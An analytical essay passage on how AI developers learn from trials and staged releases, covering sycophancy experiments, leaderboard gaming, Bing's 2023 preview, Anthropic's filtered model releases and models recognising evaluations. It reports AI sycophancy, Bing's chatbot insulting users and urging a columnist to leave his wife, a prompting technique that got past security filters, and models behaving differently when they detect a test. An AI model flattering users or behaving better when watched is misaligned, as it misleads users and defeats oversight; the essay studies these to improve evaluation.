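The best evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On prepared conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

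OpenAI made the comparison with the latest GPT-4o rather than the version it had withdrawn, which would have been easier to beat. But a model trained to get a good sycophancy score may learn what the scorer detects, and OpenAI ran both the training and the tests. The change to the A/B test is still an improvement, because OpenAI was now measuring how often the model flattered people as well as whether they liked it.

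In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and it published results from new tests. For a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used conversations resembling real traffic to estimate how often the model would break its rules in use.

Of the promises, the one to do more user testing is closest to a tryout, but the least is on record about it. OpenAI said that it planned an alpha phase only "in some cases", and that it wanted to hear from people interested in giving direct feedback. Volunteers would probably be enthusiasts, who may not run into the same problems as other users, but they could at least explain their reactions.

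Users still didn't always prefer the safer model. Some found GPT-5 cold and said that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that return visits show that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but HH had also brought people back.

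### Why approval misleads

Experiments since the withdrawal have shown that OpenAI's trial users were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's actions as justified in a randomly chosen half of the conversations and as unjustified in the rest.

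People who talked to the agreeable model were about one point more certain on a seven-point scale that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

Asking participants what they thought of the model did little to reveal its effect on them. They often called the agreeable model "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues reported that people who talked to the agreeable model mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the critical one. The researchers detected the effect by asking people about their own quarrels, which in Scriven's terms is judging an axe by its cuts rather than by inspecting the axe.

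But the critical model in this experiment disapproved of everyone, including participants who had behaved well, so some of the preference may have been a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism. For the same reason, becoming less willing to apologise wasn't always a change for the worse. The other two experiments avoid this problem by using scenarios in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and they found the same pattern. None of the three included a neutral model, because people often took neutral answers as agreement.

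In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary GPT-5.4-mini, given no special instructions, with three versions instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day week with one of these versions or the ordinary model, and another 198 used one of the four to improve emails they had written.

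The researchers also asked each version factual questions and then argued with its answers. The accurate version was right 81.9% of the time under this pressure, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, which they rated about the same.

Participants gave lower ratings to the version that disagreed and barely distinguished among the other three, including one that would give up almost any correct answer if a user objected, so more flattery did not always earn a higher rating. Each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed small differences. A developer who relied on these ratings would still have rejected the most accurate of the four versions.

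In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people each talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who picked it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice. An A/B test would have recorded only the choice, without the additional question that showed it wasn't a judgment of the advice.

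Training a model on users' preferences does not necessarily teach it to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between AI answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate, and people whose claims are correct have good reason to prefer an answer that confirms them.

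### Letting the public pick a version

Some developers try out models on the public before release without any debriefing. On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and a high score brings a lot of publicity.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private versions of their models and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies, or at its research lab. They say the project began with a complaint about how the site was treating their own models. But they also ran an experiment on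 the site, and that evidence is harder to dismiss as a grievance.

They entered two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other companies' or labs' models ranked between them. On the Arena's scale, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of the votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so 17 points corresponds to winning about 52.4% of the time. This lead was pure chance, yet it would have moved a company four places up the table. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097. That lead corresponds to about 55.5% of votes, and some of it may have been luck as well, since the margins of error overlap slightly.

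Picking the best of several scores makes luck look like quality. If s₁ to s_N are the scores of N equally good versions, each with some random error, then for two or more versions

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

where E means the average over many repetitions. The published score will tend to be too high, and the more versions a company tries, the greater the exaggeration. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but they put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another, so it is hard to say how large it would be in practice.

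Developers can legitimately choose between versions of a model by having the public vote on them, provided that the votes measure what they care about. Voting is a poor way to find faults, though, because a vote records which answer somebody preferred without the reason, and the winning version may share a fault with all the losers. Companies that run their own models on the site receive the requests people typed, so Meta could have read the conversations its versions lost and worked out why, but the voting data can't show whether it did.

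User data of this kind can change a model. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on an automatic test designed to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought little benefit on other tasks, so it helps the model's users only as far as they resemble the people who vote in the Arena.

### Feeling faster

People can also be wrong about their own work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to Dubach's (2026) summary, tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

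The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the result applies to the tools of early 2025. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers were wrong to think the tools had sped them up, although they were experienced and had just done the work. Bean and colleagues found something similar among the public. People who had done no better with an AI model were more willing to recommend it for medical questions. Self-reports like these are a weak guide to whether a product worked.

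METR (2026) then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part before and 4% for newcomers. Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the figures as very weak evidence. It believes the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial had started to lose the people and tasks that AI helped most.

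Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. The refusals show that people strongly preferred working with AI, but not how much faster it made them, since people may also like a tool because it spares them effort.

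The programmers' judgement had some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The dataset has problems, but the result suggests that people may be better at judging where a tool helps than how much. Knowing where it helps is often more useful to someone revising a product.

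### Questioning people who tried the model

A developer can question the people who test a model before release as easily as Abedor's authors questioned their students. Cheng and colleagues got written reflections from 800 people who had just finished an eight-round conversation, and paid them $4 each. (They also gave participants what psychologists call a debriefing, which means telling them what the experiment was about. In a tryout the information goes the other way.)

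The choice of question matters more than the number of people asked. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire that asks directly about behaviours such as uncritical agreement. People who had talked to a highly sycophantic chatbot rated it 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than others rated a less sycophantic one, a very large gap for this kind of research. Users can therefore recognise flattery even when their general ratings don't reveal it. However, the two chatbots were built to differ sharply, which made the difference easier to notice, and a developer has to suspect sycophancy before asking about it.

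Some users raise sycophancy without being asked. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the online discussions it examined, including worries that constant validation encouraged bad decisions. Other users defended the behaviour as supportive or therapeutic. A developer who held an open conversation with a few dozen trial users would have had some chance of hearing both views. That might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI had already heard doubts from its own experts.

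Testers' unprompted remarks have led to further research at OpenAI at least once. In 2024 the company gave outside red-teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. The testers said "thank you" to it more often and, when testing ended, "I'll miss you". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the voice inspired OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing, carried out with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month.

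The voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most fared worst on average, though that doesn't show whether heavy use made them unhappy or unhappy people used it more. The study later contributed to OpenAI's understanding of the risk to vulnerable users, as did the sycophancy episode and users' emails. No specific change to a model can be traced to what the red-teamers said.

### Summaries of a million conversations

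Developers also have the conversations themselves, but reading them raises problems of privacy and scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic designed to solve both problems by having AI read the conversations. For each conversation, a model writes a short description, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups that involve too few people, and has a model write a title and summary for each remaining group. Analysts see only the summaries that remain after another model removes any that still contain private information.

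In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio is meant to avoid exposing individuals, and Anthropic's audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Anthropic did not claim a mathematical guarantee of privacy, however, and a determined attacker might still succeed. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later examined how private information might be extracted from summaries like these.

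Anthropic analysed a million conversations and found that programming, writing and research were the most common uses of Claude, and that people writing in Japanese discussed elder care unusually often. It also found and banned a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Other analyses showed where Anthropic's safety filters were flagging harmless conversations or missing harmful ones, which helped the company improve its monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues document the ban and the improved monitoring, but no change to the model.

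Clio finds things nobody thought to look for, which is a great advantage over a questionnaire. But it covers only what people typed. The log looks the same whether someone leaves with a correct or a false belief about a headache. The original analysis also left out business customers, so it provided little information about models used inside other companies' products.

### A model as the interviewer

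Anthropic acknowledged this gap and built Anthropic Interviewer to fill it (Anthropic, 2025). It introduced the tool in December 2025 with a test on 1,250 working people, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Claude drafted a plan of questions, which researchers edited, then interviewed each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its questions to the answers. That amounts to roughly 210 to 310 hours of interviews, or several weeks of full-time interviewing for one person. Researchers analysed the transcripts with Claude's help.

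Some of the answers would help anyone revising a model. In 79% of interviews with scientists, trust and reliability were the main obstacle to using AI in their research. A mathematician said that checking the output took as long as doing the work. A chemical engineer complained that AI panders to its users and changes its answer depending on how they phrase the question. This describes sycophancy, and as far as the published account shows, nobody had asked the engineer about it.

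The interviews also confirmed that people's accounts of their own behavior need checking. Asked about AI's main role in their work, 65% said it helped them with a task and 35% said it did the task for them. In Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. Anthropic notes that the two samples contained different people and that some users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken.

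Afterwards, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at least 5 out of 7. The experiments on sycophancy are a reason to give this result little weight, though Anthropic was pleased with it. An interviewer that makes people feel understood will get good ratings whether or not it learns much. A better test would be to have human interviewers question some of the same people and compare the faults each method uncovers.

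Anthropic said that such conversations could help it improve Claude's character and training, and it invited ordinary Claude users to take part in a further round. The published account does not link any change in a model to the interviews. That isn't surprising, because the interviews were a test of the tool, and participants answered questions about AI at work in general rather than trying out a draft of anything.

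A company could use the same tool in a tryout. Claude could interview people an hour after they used an unreleased version, with the transcript available, and ask what they took away from a particular answer. Someone who knows the subject could then check whether they understood the answer correctly. Anthropic was already planning something close to this for scientists with research grants. It intended to compare their hopes for AI with summaries of their conversations.

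### Harms too rare for a sample

Developers can debrief users for most purposes, but this is harder for rare and serious harms because a trial may not include anyone affected. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 typical users would have about a one in two chance (0.9993^1,000) of including no such person. A company would need nearly 4,300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single case wouldn't show that the model had done any harm.

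Logs are better than interviews for finding harms like these, provided that somebody knows what to search for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble was a burst of emails from users to Altman and other executives that March. The users said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. By interviewing a few of these users, OpenAI might have learned what to search for in other users' conversations.

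## What staged and restricted releases have changed

A trial with 1,000 people will almost always miss a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000. A limited release can produce millions of conversations, which is the main argument for having one between testing and a full launch. But when the fault affects a user, the developer still has to hear about it and change something. In the best-known cases, developers changed filters, limits on use or the launch date, but there is little sign that they changed the model.

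### How many conversations it takes

If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n conversations go well. If p is 1 in 100,000, then 5,000 red-team conversations have about a 5% chance of showing the fault, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000. A handy rule is that a 95% chance always takes roughly 3/p conversations.

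| How often the fault appears | 100 conversations | 500 | 5,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% | 95% |

Red-teamers do better than the table suggests because they deliberately try to provoke faults. If their prompts trigger a fault 100 times as often as ordinary conversations do, 5,000 attempts will find a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 ordinary conversations more than 99% of the time. This only works for faults they think of provoking. Their conversations also aren't fully independent, since fifty people who share the same ideas about how to attack a model will keep trying the same things.

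A limited release with five million conversations should contain about 50 cases of the fault, but these help the developer only if users recognise and report them. If the fault occurs in a fraction p of n conversations and users report a fraction r of the cases, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − pr)^n. If r is 2%, the developer can expect one report on average and has a 37% chance of getting none. A single report may also arrive among thousands of complaints about other things.

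The value of r depends heavily on the fault. People notice when a chatbot insults them, but someone who believes a false claim it made about a headache doesn't know there is anything to report.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Developers may be able to learn about some rare faults without waiting for millions of conversations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a dangerous one on the two-hundredth attempt. By repeating each prompt many times, a tester can estimate its own probability of a bad answer, p_i, even if the first answer was fine. The chance of at least one bad answer to n different prompts is then

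1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

which is the earlier formula with a separate risk for each prompt.

Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger release will include worse ones than the test did. To predict how much worse, the researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p_i). Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large n,

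Q(n) ≈ c log n + d

so they fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the release.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models with prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% came that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of mistake here, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

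Jones and colleagues suggest that small beta tests could supply the prompts. This would be a good use of a first stage. A few thousand users would show what people really ask, and the developer could repeat each prompt hundreds of times without exposing anyone to the answers. It would be expensive, and the forecasts depend on later users asking the same sorts of things as earlier ones. The tester also has to specify the bad behaviour in advance, so OpenAI could have forecast the flattery of its April 2025 update this way only if it had decided to look for flattery.

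### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

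OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk, partly with outside researchers. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output. It also watched for misuse and found no strong evidence of any, as it reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

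The staged release of GPT-2 does not seem to have changed the model. OpenAI had already trained the largest version when it published the smallest, so it did not use the smaller releases to improve the largest. It used the evidence to decide whether to release the larger versions, which makes the exercise summative in Scriven's terms. Staging delayed the full release and gave other people some time to prepare. By August 2019, two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model, which weakened the case for further delay.

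OpenAI had a good reason to be slow, because nobody can recall published weights. A company can't delete the copies on other people's computers or make anyone switch to a corrected version. Someone running the weights on their own computer can leave out any separate filters and remove the model's refusals with further training. The company also doesn't see the conversations, so it hears about a fault only when somebody reports it.

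A developer can withdraw a model after release if it runs on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A company that intends to publish a model's weights can keep that option for a few months by first offering the model as a hosted service. After it publishes the weights, it can apply what it learns only to its next model.

### Bing and the complaint from November

Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or insisted that the year was still 2022. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

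A member of the public seems to have found something similar nearly three months earlier. On 23 November 2022, they complained on Microsoft's support forum that an AI chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had reportedly called them foolish and said that reporting it was pointless because nobody would listen.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicised the post after the launch. Microsoft told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020 with earlier models, and that it had used what it learned from those tests in the new Bing.

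Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave The New York Times a more troubling account in 2024. He said he had been told that a safety board run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI learned of the tests in India from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the tests had involved OpenAI's models, but later acknowledged a small trial that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4.

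Microsoft was trying the chatbot on the public before the launch, and at least one detailed complaint was on its website. It is much less clear whether the people responsible for the launch read the complaint, or how closely the November version resembled the February one. If none of them read it, the trial failed because of poor reporting, and a larger trial would have failed in the same way. If any of them did, Microsoft either thought the problem was solved or accepted the risk.

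Microsoft acted quickly once newspapers had reported the complaints. On 15 February it said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. It also reported that 71% of ratings of Bing's answers were positive, another example of how little a developer can learn from approval ratings. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It began relaxing the limits the following week and continued to do so for months.

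The preview therefore led Microsoft to change the product's limits within ten days. Shorter conversations gave the chatbot less opportunity to go wrong, but they didn't change its underlying tendency to do so, and people who had enjoyed long conversations lost them. Microsoft said it was also still tuning the system, so the model itself may have improved, though outsiders can't tell how much.

### Restricted access to Mythos

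In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* puts the number of partners at roughly 50 in April and 150 in June. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough.

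The biggest change between the preview and Fable 5 was a new set of filters, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival model, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the filters. The model had also changed. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the filters lifted, was comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger and cost less than half as much.

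Anthropic didn't attribute any of these changes to its partners' experience with the preview. It described internal testing, outside red-teamers and a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of attempts under the bounty had produced no general way past the filters. The partners' absence from this account isn't surprising, because they were given access to do the security work that the filters are meant to block. They could say a lot about the model's usefulness but little about how the filters would affect an ordinary programmer. As far as the public record shows, the restricted stage mainly gave Anthropic time to build the filters.

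Within hours of the general release, Fortune (2026) reported, researchers and developers were protesting about a safeguard disclosed in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. Two days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended the models worldwide. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, explains that the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide code that exploited one.

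Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. It still built a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government's testers at CAISI called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

The detection formula also applies to attackers. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban an account after the first few attempts. Anthropic also said the few answers that got through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Even so, a 99% success rate for the filter is less reassuring when people try to trigger a fault than when they meet it by accident.

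Poireault quotes Anthropic's admission that the new filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. It can widen the margin to catch more attacks or narrow it to interrupt fewer programmers.

Ordinary users are needed to set that margin, because their work shows how often it gets in the way. Anthropic now keeps business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms, though it says it won't train new models on the data. It had retuned the filters by September. It has not shown which users' requests, if any, led to the change, but this is the most plausible case in the 2026 releases of ordinary use changing a safeguard.

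Fable 5 also reached Anthropic's subscribers in stages, but for a different reason. Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge extra for it afterwards, until the company had enough computing capacity. Such a schedule manages demand, and a developer doesn't necessarily learn anything from it.

### A pause that depends on the filters

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay on 30 November. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

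Johnson confuses this with a separate six-week delay. Lotz (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and longest phase of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Users have no draft to try during such a delay, so nobody can learn from them.

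The pause on releases is closer to a formative stage because its end depends on repairing the filters. Fable 5's filters had already needed repairs after launch, so it makes sense to finish the next set before release. But Amodei's wording doesn't make clear whether tests, attackers or ordinary customers had exposed the shortfall. If Anthropic published the standard that the filters have to meet, outsiders could later check whether the pause had changed the filters or only delayed the release.

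Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delays costly, although the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

Amodei also promised an experiment with staged use inside Anthropic. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more broadly that AI development needs to slow down without stopping, and calls for a law requiring a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is long enough to run many automatic tests but not to find a serious fault, retrain the model and test it again, so the experiment will be useful mainly if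 Anthropic is prepared to extend the wait when it finds a problem.

### Utah's prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a different kind of staged release, a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

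These numbers are tiny for a chatbot. A fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 and a 39% chance among the first 500. But someone who knows the right answer checks every case, so r is close to 1. If a fault affects one patient in 100 and patients on their own would report 1% of the cases, checking 100 prescriptions would find the fault 63% of the time. Waiting for complaints from 5,000 patients would find it 39% of the time.

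In an earlier pilot in Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, across 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a first check of 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

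With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, physicians would see most drugs only once or twice and could easily miss a mistake about one of them. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would give them a good chance of catching a fault that affected 1% of renewals in that class. Sampling 10% afterwards takes less work but finds faults more slowly. To have a 95% chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 fault, physicians would have to review 3,000 renewals, which at 10% would take about 30,000 renewals to accumulate.

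Doctors may also check less carefully over time. A doctor who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may only glance at the next one. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, with a safeguard to stop them reaching a patient, would show how carefully the doctors were reading.

So far, the stages in Utah have changed how closely physicians supervise the AI, but there is no public evidence yet that a doctor's correction has led either company to revise its system. The state will judge the Doctronic pilot on safety, access, patient satisfaction, cost, and whether people get and take their medicine on time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions*. Those measures are useful for deciding whether to continue the pilot, but a developer would learn more from a list of every prescription that a physician refused or changed, with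 the reason.

### The people who go first

Every stage with real users exposes some of them to faults that the developer hasn't found. In Fortune (2026), John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to the Doctronic pilot, saying that any clinical decision without proper oversight by a physician puts patients at risk. The patients also pay $4 for each renewal.

The usual reply is that somebody has to be first, and a small group is better than a large one. In the example of a 1-in-100,000 fault, a limited release of five million conversations affects about 50 people. If the developer skipped that stage, went straight to 100 million conversations a day and took a week to notice the fault, it would affect about 7,000. The limited release prevents this larger harm only if the developer acts on the first 50 cases, because an unfixed fault carries over into the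 full release.

Who the early users are and what they know also matters. Glasswing's partners were professionals who understood why access was restricted, and people on Bing's waiting list knew they were joining a preview. The person who complained in November 2022 seems not to have known what the chatbot was. Early users should at least know they are in a trial and have an easy way to send feedback to somebody who will read it.

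Utah's first stage goes further, because a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. An AI company can't have a doctor review every conversation, but it could ask the first few thousand users of a new model to let clinicians read their medical questions the same day and contact anyone who had received dangerous advice. The clinicians would protect those users and give the developer a list of the model's mistakes with the correct answers.

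## Comparisons of behaviour in tests and in use

A developer can fix a fault before release only if it appears in testing. One of the two doubts about applying Scriven's practice to AI was that a model that behaves well in testing may behave differently in use.

A model's behaviour in tests and in use can differ for ordinary reasons. After release, businesses give the model their own system prompts and connect it to email and files. It may have access to earlier conversations, continue one for far longer than any test lasted, or work alongside other AI agents. Users also ask for different things as they find out what a new model can do. A stranger reason is test recognition, in which a model treats its situation as a test.

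Behaviour drifts even while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used AI graders to look for 20 kinds of fault in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The rate of a typical fault varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI was also editing system prompts in those months, so users may not have caused much of the drift, but editing the prompts also changes the model's context.

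OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a test for faults that emerge only in long conversations. An AI plays a difficult user talking about mental health, emotional dependence or self-harm, and the course of the conversation depends on the model's replies. Graders check every reply instead of only the last.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model may correctly identify a test when asked, mention testing without being asked, or behave differently because it is being tested. This change in behaviour matters most and is the hardest of the three to measure.

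In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described work with OpenAI in 2025 that looked for signs in models' written reasoning that they recognised tests. Some of the training meant to improve alignment had at least doubled the rate of test recognition. In one large training run, the rate rose from 2% in an early snapshot to 20.6% in a late one. Test recognition may therefore distort results less in early snapshots, although these differ more than late ones from the product that users will get.

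Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2 in three ways. Separate copies of the model classified each exchange as real use or a test. Monitors also searched the written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the work. The replayed conversations in the table are real ones for which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply.

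| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

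The near-perfect scores in the first column are less worrying than they look. The copies had been told to look for tests, and mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from people doing homework or casually trying the model out. Recognising a mathematics competition also has little effect on the result, since a model can't fake a correct answer. Recognition is a problem in tests of honesty or restraint, because a model can pass them by behaving better than it would in use.

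The 26.8% rate for scheming tests is an average across tests with very different rates. One test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, supplied more than half the samples and had a rate of 43.68%, while eight of the 15 tests produced no mentions. Developers could therefore replace the worst tests and keep the rest. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool for this, which measures both how easily models recognise a particular test and how good each model is at recognising tests in general.

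A little algebra shows why recognition matters. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation for a test and at rate b when it doesn't, and that it takes a fraction q of situations for tests. The rate that an observer sees is

qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose a model shows some behaviour 1% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 5% of the time when it believes it is in real use (invented figures). If it believes it is in a test nearly all the time in conventional tests, but only about 5% of the time in real use, the measured rate would be about 1% in the tests and the actual rate 4.8% in use. Running the same tests a thousand more times would only give a more precise estimate of the 1% rate. The true gap is probably smaller, because a model busy with a task may never consider whether it is in a test, even if it could answer correctly when asked.

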